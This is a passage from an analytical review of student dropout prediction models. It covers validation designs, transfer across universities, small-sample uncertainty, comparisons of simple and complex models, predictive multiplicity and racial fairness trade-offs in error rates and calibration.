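Universities use predictors on students who enter after the period covered by the training data, so the natural test is on a later cohort. Papers often treat the two versions of this test as the same.

In leave-one-cohort-out testing, the analyst trains a model on all entry years but one, tests it on the year left out, and repeats this for each year. Paz did this with 1,343 engineering students in 15 cohorts, and describes it as mimicking the use of past cohorts to predict a new one. That is true only for the last cohort, because the models for all the others were also trained on students who entered later. The method can show whether performance is steady from year to year, but not whether a model built in one year would have worked in the next.

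After removing the two leaking inputs, Paz reports an accuracy of 93.3% and an AUC of 0.978. About 57% of these students dropped out, so this accuracy is far above what predicting dropout for everyone would achieve. Results this high are a reason to check the remaining inputs. The most important is the date of the student's last activity, which has three times the weight of the next. The paper doesn't discuss whether that date is cut off at the third semester, which would make it a fair input, or comes from the full record, which would reveal when each student stopped studying.

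Students who were still enrolled at the end of the data count as non-dropouts, which makes recent cohorts seem less likely to drop out than they are. Because cohort and date of entry are both inputs, a model trained on earlier and later cohorts can estimate from those inputs alone how many students in a given cohort were labelled "dropout".

A strictly forward test uses a model trained only on students who entered before those it is tested on. *CAPIRE* (2025), a study of strikes and inflation that appears to use the same 1,343 students, predicts whether a student will drop out in the next semester. It trains its model on students who entered in 2004–2010 and tests it on those who entered in 2011 and 2012. It then extends the training period in steps, ending with training on 2004–2018 entrants and testing on 2019 entrants.

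This is a better design, but ordering students by entry year doesn't quite order predictions by date. The study follows students for up to 12 semesters, so the records of a 2010 entrant can run into 2015. Unless the analyst cuts off the training records when the test begins, a model may use the effects of a 2013 strike on older students to predict how the same strike affected newer ones.

The problem is worse for outcomes that take years to observe. A university predicting six-year graduation for its 2020 entrants on arrival could have trained only on people who entered by 2014, so a realistic test leaves a six-year gap between the last training cohort and the test cohort. Training on the 2019 entrants and testing on the 2020 entrants would also go forward in time, but nobody could have built that model in 2020, because the six-year outcomes of the 2019 entrants were not yet known.

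Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl (2026), in *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction*, avoid these problems by ordering all data by calendar date. They replayed website logs from a South African university as if the predictor had been running at the time. Each week's predictions used only activity up to that week. The outcome became available seven days later, and only then could they use it to update the model. They chose the models' settings on data up to February 2016, used the following 14 months to calibrate the models and set thresholds, and tested on 49,329 predictions from April 2017 to May 2019.

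The three models compared had AUCs between 0.755 and 0.774. This is credible evidence of how well a live system could predict whether a student who was active on a course website this week would be inactive next week, which happened 37.7% of the time. Such inactivity is easier to predict than dropout, and many of the inactive students may have had no reason to log in.

When a predictor is used partway through a degree, its training records should stop at the same point in students' studies as the records of the students it will score. The Virginia study matched its sample to current students for this reason.

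### Moving a predictor to another university

A college with few students or poor records may want to use a model built elsewhere. Companies sell such models, but *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the vendors do not share the technical details, so buyers can't easily check the models.

Gardner and colleagues tested how well dropout models work across four public universities in the United States. Privacy rules prevented the universities from pooling their records, so each trained a model to predict which of its own first-year students would drop out, and shared only the model's weights. Putting the four sets of records into a common format took a year. The researchers then compared each university's own model with three alternatives: a single model from another university, a vote among the outside models, and a "stacked"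 combination of models.

The vote performed about as well as the local model at all four universities, although it used no local training data. Stacking did not improve on the vote. This is encouraging for colleges that can't build their own predictor. However, the common format left out information that some of the universities lacked, so a university with richer records might have built a better local model than the one tested. The four were also public universities that could spend a year preparing data, so the result may not hold for a small college with poor records.

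Borrowing a single model is riskier. Gardner and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jayaprakash and colleagues, who built a warning system at a liberal arts college and applied it at four partner institutions. Recall, the share of at-risk students the system flagged, fell from 85% at the original college to between 61% and 84% at the partners, with an average of 75%. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, and a borrowed threshold will produce too many or too few flags wherever the base rate differs. A college that buys a predictor should therefore test it on its own past students, and recalibrate it if necessary, before acting on any score.

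### Silent trials and testing after launch

In a silent trial, Ruth's university would score all its first-year students in January, keep the scores hidden, and compare them with the enrolment list in the autumn. Advisers would work as before. Hospitals test clinical predictors this way before showing doctors the predictions.

A silent trial tests the predictor on data as they would arrive in real use, which a historical test does not. For example, lecturers may upload grades late, so that a fifth of first-term averages are missing on the day of scoring even though the archive is complete. The results take most of a year, and nobody calls the flagged students during that time. If the university wasn't calling them before, the trial doesn't deprive them of help. In admissions, even a silent trial has a major limitation, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

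Testing has to continue after launch, because courses, grading and financial aid change. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl found that performance varied from week to week over two years but did not steadily decline. But their models kept updating as outcomes came in, so the finding is little evidence that a model would hold up without updates.

Performance is also harder to measure once advisers act on the flags. At Ruth's university, 30 of the 60 flagged students did not return. If calls had persuaded 10 of those 30 to stay, precision would have fallen from 50% to 33% and recall from 60% to 50%, even though the predictor was unchanged and the calls had worked. Retraining the model on that year's records would then lower the estimated risk for students like those who needed a call. The university should at least record whom it contacted. If it can't call every flagged student, it could choose at random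 which ones to leave out and use them to check the predictor.

### How much can a small test show?

Suppose a university tests its predictor on 300 students, of whom 30 drop out, and the predictor flags 21 of the 30. Recall is 70%. A standard way to express the uncertainty is Wilson's 95% interval:

interval = [r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed recall of 0.70, z is 1.96, and n is 30 rather than 300 because only the students who drop out count towards recall. The interval runs from 52% to 83%, so the predictor may miss anywhere from one in six dropouts to almost half of them.

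Suppose the predictor that caught 21 of the 30 dropouts also flagged 54 of the 270 students who stayed. Its false-alarm rate of 20% is more certain than its recall, with an interval of 16% to 25%, because it comes from more students. Precision is 21 out of 75, or 28%, with an interval of 19% to 39%. A second predictor that caught 24 of the 30 dropouts would have a recall of 80%, but a difference of three students is too small to justify choosing one over the other. To estimate recall to within about 5 percentage points, the university would need about 320 dropouts, or 3,200 students at the same base rate.

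A test set can have many rows but far fewer students. The weekly test by da Silva and colleagues contained 232,417 rows, but these came from 9,778 enrolments, of which 2,216 ended in withdrawal. Rows from one student resemble each other, so treating them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers avoided this by resampling whole enrolments. In the second paper, da Silva and colleagues report a concordance of 0.674 for their best early-course model, with an interval of 0.663 to 0.684. They warn that the uncertainty is at least this large, since the interval doesn't reflect how the model would change if they retrained it on different students. It also leaves out differences between courses, which can be much larger, judging by the five held-out runs in the first paper.

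### What a validation report should state

Medical researchers have a reporting guideline for predictors, TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024. Its 27 items cover studies that build or test a clinical prediction model, whether by regression or machine learning. Among other things, it asks researchers to justify the sample size, explain any rebalancing, describe how the test data differ from the training data and give confidence intervals. Most of this applies equally well to universities. A report on a student-success predictor should state:

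- which students the training and test data cover, their years of entry and the reasons for any exclusions
- the outcome, its time limit and the treatment of students who are still enrolled
- the date of the prediction and the latest date from which each input can come
- whether the split is by record, student, entry year or calendar date, and whether anyone is on both sides
- how many models and settings the analyst tried, and on which records
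- the number of students who failed and who succeeded in each part of the data, before and after any rebalancing
- the threshold, the four cells it produces and the intervals around recall, precision and the false-alarm rate
- AUC and calibration on real students from the most recent cohort with known outcomes
- who has seen or acted on the scores since the predictor went live

A complete report can still describe a poor test, but it lets outsiders find the fault. If Paz's study of engineering students stated the cut-off for the date of last activity, readers could check whether this input, the most important in the model, leaks information about the outcome.

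## How well do the predictors perform in such tests?

In published tests, predictors of dropout or graduation mostly have an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 when students enter and 0.8 to 0.9 after a year of study. Most of these tests use random splits, so the AUC may be somewhat lower for future students.

### The Virginia study

*Bringing Transparency to Predictive Analytics*, by Bird, Castleman and colleagues, compared six types of model on the records of 331,254 students who entered Virginia's community colleges between 2007 and 2012. The Education Next article discussed earlier is based on this study. Of these students, 34% graduated within six years, so the baseline accuracy is 66%.

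The researchers first varied the data but kept the same model, a linear regression. With basic inputs such as parents' education, cumulative grade average and courses completed, the AUC was 0.76. These records ran until the student graduated or six years had passed. When the researchers cut them off at random points, to match how long current students had been enrolled, the AUC rose to 0.81. More detailed inputs, such as each term's grades and the difficulty of the courses, raised it to 0.88.

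They then tried different models on the same data. Cox regression models the time until an event, here graduation. XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Model | AUC | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that nobody graduates | 0.5 | 66% |
| Linear regression | 0.878 | 82.2% |
| Logistic regression | 0.882 | 82.6% |
| Cox regression | 0.879 | 81.9% |
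| Random forest | 0.889 | 81.9% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.896 | 83.0% |
| XGBoost | 0.902 | 84.2% |

At a college with 33,000 students, the linear regression would make about 5,300 more correct predictions than the baseline, and XGBoost would add another 681. At the usual price of $300,000 a year for a commercial predictor, each of those 681 would cost about $440. Education Next instead gives a cost of $4,688 per additional at-risk student identified, which implies only 64 such students. The article doesn't explain the calculation.

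A college should not expect an AUC of 0.88 for its new students. The sample included students at all stages of their studies, and outcomes are much easier to predict for students who have almost finished than for those who have just arrived. Education Next also does not describe any test on a later cohort.

### Do complex models do better?

Other studies have found similarly small gains from complex models. Yanagiura compared a logistic regression on 13 first-year milestones, such as passing college mathematics, with models that used 497 inputs. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (Glandorf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared six types of model on 33,133 students at the University of California, Irvine. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Student Retention Prediction* (Nucum, 2026) studied engineering students at Tennessee Technological University and held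 out the 2024 cohort for testing.

| Study | AUC of logistic regression | AUC of best complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues | 0.882 | 0.902 |
| Yanagiura | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Glandorf and colleagues, after one year | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| Nucum, later cohort | 0.897 | 0.896 |

Nucum chose XGBoost as the final model partly because its recall was 80.9%, against 77.9% for logistic regression. If the test cohort had 68 dropouts, as these percentages suggest, XGBoost identified two more of them than logistic regression did. Rebalancing with SMOTE lowered XGBoost's AUC on the test cohort from 0.896 to 0.874.

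Kung and Yu compared five methods in *Interpretable Models Do Not Compromise Accuracy or Fairness in Predicting College Success*. Logistic regression was marginally the most accurate, correctly predicting 70.1% of course results and 72.4% of later grade averages. Success meant scoring above the class median, so the baseline accuracy was about 50%.

Yanagiura argues that the 13 milestones already capture most of the useful information in a transcript, so hundreds of further inputs from it add little. The simple model's probabilities were also more accurate than the random forest's. Yanagiura says the simple model was right for about 80% of students, but the reported error rates imply 76%, slightly below the baseline of 77.6%. The threshold was meant to balance the two kinds of error, not to maximise accuracy.

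*Predictive Models for Educational Purposes*, a review of 124 studies, concludes instead that machine learning consistently outperforms traditional models. That finding is compatible with the table if "outperforms" includes gains of 0.01 or 0.02. Also, a researcher who tries five complex models and one simple one gives the complex models five chances to come first.

Hidayat, Afuan and Jannah (2026) report the most impressive result for a complex model in *Prescriptive Learning Analytics for Student Dropout*. They trained five types of model on records from 2018–2021 and tested them on records from 2022. CatBoost, which also builds trees in sequence, did best, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.89. Random guessing would score about 0.06, because only 6.2% of the records ended in dropout. By comparison, the best model at Irvine scored 0.58 after one year, with a dropout rate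 of 13%.

A result so far above the others needs checking. Each record is an enrolment, so the same student may appear in both the training years and 2022. The inputs also cover a full year of website and Wi-Fi activity, and some students may have stopped attending before the year ended.

### Language models and pretrained models

Nucum used language models to turn advisers' notes into inputs for predictors, such as "financial crisis" and "withdrawal risk". The tone of the notes somewhat influenced the predictions, but failed courses and grades mattered more. Nucum gives no scores for the same predictors without the notes, so it is unclear how much the notes add to accuracy.

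*SentiDrop* (2025) added distance-learning students' comments, analysed with an early language model called BERT, to their background and activity data. On the following year's students, accuracy was 84%, against 82% for the baseline model. *Beyond classical and contemporary models* (2025) reports a larger gain among 4,423 distance learners. Its system's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each outcome, was seven points higher than that of the best model without text. This larger gain is promising, but a university would need to see it repeated on a later cohort before relying on it.

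*Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4 by asking it directly whether learners would drop out. It was right 71.6% of the time without examples and 77.9% with the best of four sets of examples. Choosing the best of four inflates the second figure a little, and neither figure means much without the dropout rate. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to what current language models could do.

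TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on artificial tables of data. Given a university's past records, it can score new students without the usual training. *Towards efficient student performance prediction with TabPFN* proposes it for universities with few records. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on the latest version, lists many uses, including several in medicine. However, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) compared TabPFN with twelve older methods on twelve medical tasks and found that the older methods performed equally well. It is an open question whether TabPFN would beat a logistic regression on later cohorts of students.

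### Equally accurate models flag different people

XGBoost rated as high-risk only 60% of the Virginia students whom the linear regression had rated as high-risk. If each model flagged 3,300 of a college's 33,000 students at that rate of agreement, both would flag the same 1,980, and each would flag 1,320 whom the other did not. Similar models agreed more often. Education Next reports that 86% of the students in the linear regression's riskiest tenth were also in the logistic regression's. For the random forest and the neural network, the overlap was only half.

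Two models can have similar accuracy and still disagree often, because they can be wrong about different students. If two models make different yes-or-no predictions about a student, one of them must be wrong. The linear regression was wrong about 18% of students and XGBoost about 16%, so they could have disagreed about 2% to 34% of students.

The models probably disagree less about who will graduate than the 60% figure suggests. Two-thirds of the students didn't graduate, so the group at high risk must have been much larger than a tenth. One model may put a student in the riskiest tenth while another model puts her in the next tenth, even though both give her little chance of graduating. The difference still matters to her if the college has only 3,300 places in its support programme.

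Competing models with nearly the same accuracy can make conflicting predictions about the same cases. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) studies how often it occurs. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) warns that an arbitrary choice among such models could unjustifiably restrict a student's opportunities. In *Rashomon effect in Educational Research*, Kuzilek and Cavuş (2024) found in Open University data that different models ranked the importance of students' characteristics differently. The reasons a university gives a student may therefore be arbitrary too.

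Ruth's 33% is just above her university's threshold, and an equally accurate model might give her 26%. If the score only determines who gets a phone call, advisers could average several models or call every student whom at least one model flags. Averaging would also make admissions decisions less arbitrary, but a rejected applicant could still point to an equally accurate model that would have admitted her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses this problem as a "crisis of justifiability", a term from earlier work.

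Defenders of selection can reply that admissions officers also disagree, and that any university with limited places must separate applicants who are almost identical. That is a good reply for applicants near the cut-off. A university could find out how many other applicants are affected by counting the decisions that change when it switches between equally accurate models. It could then have people review those cases.

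### The date of the prediction

Jacob and Henriques (2023), in *Educational Data Mining to Predict Bachelors Students' Success*, built one predictor for students entering a Portuguese business school and another for the end of their first year. Failure meant not graduating within three years. They tested both on 683 randomly chosen students, of whom 45% failed, so the baseline accuracy was 55%. With failure as the outcome to detect, the best models performed as follows:

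| | At entry | After first year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 85% |
| Recall | 60% | 77% |
| Precision | 68% | 89% |
| False-alarm rate | 24% | 8% |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Some of this improvement follows from simple arithmetic. The degree requires 180 credits, or 60 a year, and none of the students who earned fewer than 30 in their first year graduated on time. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a similar effect with scientists' h-index, a citation measure that accumulates over a career. Its future value is easy to predict largely because it includes past citations. A predictor that relies on accumulated credits can be very accurate and still give an adviser little information beyond what is on the transcript.

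Glandorf and colleagues used twelve years of records from Irvine to track how their random forest's performance changed term by term. At entry, it was no more accurate than predicting that everyone would stay, although it ranked students somewhat better than chance. Its AUC was 0.76 after one term, 0.83 after one year and 0.91 after two. Accuracy was 90.2% after one year, compared with a baseline of 86.9%, and 94.0% after two, compared with 88.8%.

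The two-year figures partly reflect students who had already left. The study counted someone as a dropout only after four consecutive terms without courses, so the students whose outcomes were being predicted could include some who had been gone for several terms. By the end of the second year, the number of terms enrolled was by far the most important input.

Other studies show a similar pattern. In Yanagiura's study, the AUC was 0.70 using background information, institution, major and full-time status, and 0.84 using only the first-year milestones. *Crossing individual university boundaries* (Berens, Diem and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole Swiss higher education system and reports an AUC of 0.79 before enrolment and 0.89 after the fourth semester. Da Silva and colleagues studied the Open University's distance learners and tested eight models without activity data and then without background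 data. In all eight, removing the activity data worsened the ranking more.

Universities make admission decisions when they know least about a student. If the Portuguese school had rejected everyone flagged at entry, the share of its students graduating on time would have risen from 55% to 70%. But it would have turned away 275 of the 683, including 89 who did graduate on time. Glandorf and colleagues list misuse for admissions among the risks of their system. A later section covers Danish results from before admission. The lack of information may also affect some groups more than others. Bird, Castleman and Song find in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* that administrative data are less useful for predicting the success of Black students, particularly new ones.

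Predictions are also less reliable for students at intermediate risk. *Early Indicators of Student Success* (Attewell, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) used records from public colleges in Illinois, New York, Texas and Virginia. Its models identified the students at the highest and lowest risk fairly well, but a "murky middle" of students had close to even chances of graduating.

Attewell and colleagues oppose using the scores to discourage students from attempting a degree, because about 5% of those identified as high-risk would have completed one. That figure comes from predictions that use first-semester results. When predictions used only the information available at entry to four-year colleges, between 8% and 24% of even the riskiest 1% of students graduated, depending on the state. More than 5% of the applicants an admissions office rejected as high-risk would therefore have graduated.

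### Is there a ceiling?

Whether Ruth stays depends partly on what happens after her university scores her. She may fall ill, lose the job that pays her rent or decide she wants a different career. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) identifies such later events as one source of error that no model can remove. Others are unrecorded facts and facts recorded too coarsely, such as a family income known only as "low".

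Life outcomes can be very hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers competed to predict outcomes for children in a survey of more than 4,000 US families. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems*, the best models reached an R² of only about 0.2 for several outcomes, meaning their squared error was about 20% lower than if they had predicted the average for everyone. Dropout after a year of university may well be more predictable, because it is closer in time and easier to relate to existing records.

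The records available to a model put a ceiling on its accuracy. Suppose 100 students have the same records as Ruth, and 33 of them leave. A model that uses only those records must give all 100 the same score. It makes the fewest errors by predicting that all of them will return, which is wrong for 33. In general, if a share q of the students with identical records leave, the lowest possible error rate for them is the smaller of q and 1 − q. Averaging this over all students gives the lowest possible error rate for the whole university. Few students have identical records, so analysts can only estimate that rate.

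New information can raise this ceiling. If Ruth's university learned which of the 100 students worked 30 hours a week, it might be able to distinguish many of those who leave from those who stay. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that claims about predictability always depend on the information available, and that nobody can know whether a model has reached the practical limit.

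Some evidence suggests that the records now limit accuracy more than the models do. In Virginia, changing the data raised the AUC by 0.12, while changing the model raised it by only 0.02. Attewell and colleagues also cite research showing that half of college dropouts leave in good academic standing, so grades alone would probably miss many of them. If adding surveys or financial records substantially improved predictions for later cohorts, without changing the prediction date, the highest achievable accuracy would be above what current results suggest. If the best results fell once researchers removed data leaks and tested on later students, current predictors would be further from perfect than they seem, and the highest achievable accuracy might be lower too.

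A university could also interview students who left despite a low estimated risk. Better data might have revealed that a student was already planning to leave when the model scored her, but it probably would not have helped predict a departure caused by an illness that began a year later. Predictions made at admission leave the most time for such events.

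## Are the errors the same for every group of students?

In most US studies, models wrongly predict failure for a larger share of the Black and Hispanic students who succeed than of the White students who succeed. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the models unfair, because such gaps are hard to avoid when groups graduate at different rates.

### Error rates in a national sample

Gándara and colleagues used a survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. They trained four types of model on 27 inputs, then tested them on 30 random splits of the data. The average accuracy was 77%, with no significant difference between the models. The inputs included first-year university grades, so an admissions office could not have made these predictions.

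The first three rows of the table give the paper's graduation rates, converted to failure rates, and the errors of its random forest. The other rows are calculated from those three.

| | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not graduate (base rate) | 28% | 27% | 37% | 44% |
| False-alarm rate | 12% | 6% | 21% | 19% |
| Share of failures missed | 65% | 73% | 28% | 33% |
| *Calculated:* accuracy | 73% | 76% | 76% | 75% |
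| *Calculated:* accuracy of flagging nobody | 72% | 73% | 63% | 56% |
| *Calculated:* share flagged | 18% | 12% | 40% | 40% |
| *Calculated:* precision | 53% | 63% | 66% | 74% |

For White students, the model was correct for 88% of the 71.8% who graduated and 35% of the 28.2% who didn't, so its accuracy was 0.718 × 0.88 + 0.282 × 0.35, or 73%. Predicting that every White student will graduate is barely less accurate, at 72%. For Black students, the model was 19 percentage points more accurate than predicting that every student will graduate.

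The model made about as many errors for Black students as for White students, but more of them were false alarms. For every 100 White students, it made about 27 errors (9 false alarms and 18 missed failures). For every 100 Black students, it made about 26 (11 false alarms and 15 missed failures). Among students who went on to graduate, Black students were 1.6 times as likely as White students to be flagged. The American Educational Research Association's press release *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024) quotes Gándara as saying that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students and make more errors. This is true of false alarms but not of total errors.

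These calculations are rough. All four accuracies are below the reported average of 77%, so the published figures don't fit together exactly. Gándara and Anahideh later gave slightly different error rates, which would put accuracy at 74% for White students and 72% for Black students. Overall accuracy is therefore about the same for the two groups, and the figures are too imprecise to show which is higher.

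Who is harmed depends on how a university uses the flags. If it used them to select students, it would turn away 19% of the Black students who would have graduated and 12% of the White ones. If it used them to offer support, it would fail to call 65% of the White students who were going to drop out and 33% of the Black ones. Gándara and Anahideh also note that such a predictor could overlook White and Asian students who need help.

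### Why equal precision leads to unequal false alarms

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how false alarms depend on the base rate. Her subject was scores that estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, but the formula applies to any predictor that flags people:

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

This is the earlier precision formula, solved for the false-alarm rate. The middle factor, (1 − precision) / precision, is the number of false alarms per correct flag.

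Suppose two groups have 1,000 students each, and the predictor has a precision and recall of 60% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 200 | 450 |
| Correct flags | 120 | 270 |
| False alarms | 80 | 180 |
| Succeed | 800 | 550 |
| **False-alarm rate** | **10%** | **33%** |

Flagged students are equally likely to fail in both groups, and the same share of failing students is flagged in each. Yet a student who is going to succeed is more than three times as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A. If the university required a false-alarm rate of 10% in both groups and kept recall at 60%, group B could have only 55 false alarms. Precision there would be 83%, so a flagged student in group B would be much more likely to fail than a flagged student in group A.

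The conflict doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves. Let x be the average score of students who succeed and y the average score of those who fail, and suppose that both are the same in every group. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its failure rate:

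p = (1 − p) × x + p × y

Rearranging gives x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side is 0.25 for group A and 0.82 for group B. Both equations can hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, meaning the predictor is perfect. With an imperfect predictor and unequal failure rates, a university has to give up either calibration or equal average scores.

Forcing a predictor to satisfy one fairness measure can also make others worse. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a simulated admissions example in which requiring equal acceptance rates widened the gaps between groups in precision and in the share of qualified applicants accepted.

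### Bias or base rates?

The best-known dispute over such gaps concerns COMPAS, a score that some US courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS biased, reporting that among defendants who were not rearrested, it had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as higher risk. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Chouldechova's formula shows that both findings could be true because the groups had different rearrest rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

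In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that unequal false-alarm rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for people over six feet tall, where the organisers can measure only each person's stride length. If stride predicts height equally well for both sexes, a single cut-off will wrongly exclude a larger share of the men under six feet than of the women under six feet. To equalise those shares, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall. Long concludes that a fair procedure needs calibrated scores and a threshold that gives proper weight to each person's interests.

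He also considers a programme that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false-alarm rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. Similarly, if a university used a predictor to offer help and equalised false-alarm rates, it would have to stop offering help to some Black students whose risk was as high as that of White students it still helped.

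However, Long goes too far in saying that a calibrated predictor with one threshold must produce more false alarms in the group with the higher base rate. If every student in a group had a 29% risk of failing, a 30% threshold would produce no false alarms there. A group with a failure rate of only 20% could still have some if some of its students had risks above 30%.

The information used to produce the scores therefore matters as well as the base rate. Suppose a university knew only whether each student belonged to group A or group B. It would give everyone in group A a risk of 20% and everyone in group B a risk of 45%. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but a 30% threshold would flag all of group B and nobody in group A. Better records would let the university separate the students in group B who are likely to succeed from those who aren't. If the university could have collected those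 records but didn't, it can't justify the scores by showing that they are calibrated.

Base rates could account for much of the gap in false-alarm rates that Gándara and colleagues found between Black and White students. If precision and recall had been equal for both groups, the false-alarm rate would have been twice as high for Black students as for White students, and it was actually 1.6 times as high. Base rates are a weaker explanation for the Hispanic students' results. Hispanic students failed less often than Black students (37% compared with 44%), but the model flagged 40% of each group. This may be due to chance, because results for the smaller groups varied considerably between the 30 splits, or the inputs may describe Hispanic students less well.

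Researchers also disagree about the cause of unequal rates. Gándara and colleagues attribute the different graduation rates to injustices such as segregated schools, unequal funding, biased teachers and barriers to building family wealth. They argue that a model trained on the results will carry those injustices into its predictions. Gándara and Anahideh add that the models lack data on factors that may matter particularly to Black and Hispanic students, such as campus climate and family support.

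Chouldechova and Long work out what the different base rates imply for the errors. Neither claims that the base rates are just. Long points out that COMPAS is meant to predict reoffending, but its makers can observe only rearrest, which also depends on the police. Graduation is easier to observe than crime, but its definition can cause a similar problem. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a college in Ontario that counts students as unsuccessful not only if they fail their courses but also if they transfer or run out of money.

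Baker and Hawn, in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, distinguish statistical bias, which comes from unrepresentative samples and faulty measurements, from societal bias, which comes from accurate records of an unjust world. Better data can reduce statistical bias. But if poor schooling has lowered a student's chance of graduating, a more accurate model will still give her a high risk score. That is a good reason to offer her help. If the same score were used for selection, she would lose a place because of the schooling she received, although an advocate of selection can reply that admitting her without help may leave her with debt and no degree.

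### Two conclusions from the same predictors

In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, Bird and colleagues tested two logistic regressions on later students at Virginia's community colleges. One predicted whether a student would get at least a C in a course, and the other predicted whether a student would earn a credential within six years. Neither model used race as an input. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the other figures with Chouldechova's formula.

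| | Course: White | Course: Black | Credential: White | Credential: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of failure | 20% | 31% | 61% | 78% |
| Recall | 52% | 60% | 84% | 91% |
| Precision | 49% | 56% | 87% | 90% |
| *Calculated:* false-alarm rate | 14% | 21% | 20% | 36% |
| AUC | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.893 | 0.880 |

Both models are too pessimistic about Black students when judged by false alarms, but Bird and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by looking at calibration. If a college flagged the 30% of course enrolments with the lowest predicted chance of success, 53.8% of the flagged White students would pass, compared with 47.2% of the flagged Black students. For the credential model, the figures are 4.1% and 3.4%. They conclude that the models underestimate the risk for Black students near the threshold, so some of those students would miss out on help that went to White students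 at lower risk.

They simulated a correction to measure the size of the problem. They repeatedly moved a flag from the flagged White student with the highest predicted chance of success to the unflagged Black student with the lowest, until flagged Black and White students succeeded equally often. When the course model flagged the riskiest tenth, the correction increased the number of flagged Black students by 23.3% and reduced the number of flagged White students by 14%.

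This method probably overstates the miscalibration. Black students had lower predicted chances of success overall, so those who were flagged would tend to be further below the threshold, and would succeed less often even if every score were correct. Suppose the scores are correct and every flagged student has either a 10% or a 30% chance of success. If half of the flagged Black students and a quarter of the flagged White students have the lower chance, the two groups succeed 20% and 25% of the time. The simulation would still replace some of the White students.

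Comparing students with nearly the same score avoids this problem. In the course model, White students passed more often than Black students at almost every level of predicted success, so the miscalibration is real. The evidence is weaker for the credential model, whose low and middle scores were better calibrated.

These numbers come from a 2023 working paper, and some changed before publication. In the working paper, the credential model's bias was nearly four times as high for the riskiest tenth of students as for the riskier half. In the abstract Bird and colleagues published in 2025, it was more than five times as high.

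The models also rank Black students slightly less accurately, as measured by AUC. Bird and colleagues tested several explanations for the bias. Training on equal numbers of Black and non-Black students didn't remove the miscalibration, and neither did building separate models for the most popular courses and programmes. The length of students' records did matter, because miscalibration was more than twice as high among first-term students as among returning ones, and Black students were more likely to have been enrolled for only one term.

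Bird and colleagues conclude that the colleges' records may contain less information relevant to Black students' success, and suggest adding school transcripts or surveys. This is plausible, but a lower AUC can also mean that the students in a group are more alike. The differences, 0.024 and 0.013, are small anyway. The result for first-term students is more worrying for selection, because an applicant has no university record.

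Such miscalibration would have a different effect in selection. If the scores are too optimistic about Black students, a common cut-off would admit some of them ahead of White applicants with a better chance of success. Bird and colleagues make this point about using the credential model to choose students for an honours programme. A later section covers group differences in the Danish admissions study.

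### Removing race from the inputs

Leaving race out of a model changes little, because other inputs carry much of the same information. In Virginia, Black students' cumulative grade averages were 15–20% lower than White students', so a model that used grades would still give the two groups different scores.

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) used data on 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at a large US public university to predict which first-year students would not return the following autumn. They trained their models on earlier cohorts and tested them on students who entered in 2018. They compared models that included gender, minority status, financial need and whether a student was the first in the family to attend college with models that left out all four. Overall performance was the same, but the models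 that included these attributes were marginally fairer.

In Virginia, adding race to the course model reduced the miscalibration without changing the AUC. The weight for being Black was −0.3, which multiplies the odds of passing by 0.74. If the model gave a White student a 75% chance of passing, it would give a Black student with otherwise identical records a 69% chance. In the credential model, the weight was only −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, and adding race made the miscalibration slightly worse.

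Race and similar characteristics may matter more when a model predicts admissions officers' decisions. In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (2023), a model's top-ranked applicants included 91.9% of those the college had admitted. When the model did not use these characteristics, the figure fell to 87.1%. The characteristics therefore helped predict whom the college admitted, but this comparison does not measure whether those students went on to succeed.

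Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a university should predict success as accurately as it can, using race if that helps, and pursue fairness when it decides how to use the scores. It could, for example, set different thresholds for different groups. In their simulation of college admissions, including race in the prediction could let a university admit a more diverse class without admitting students who were less likely to succeed.

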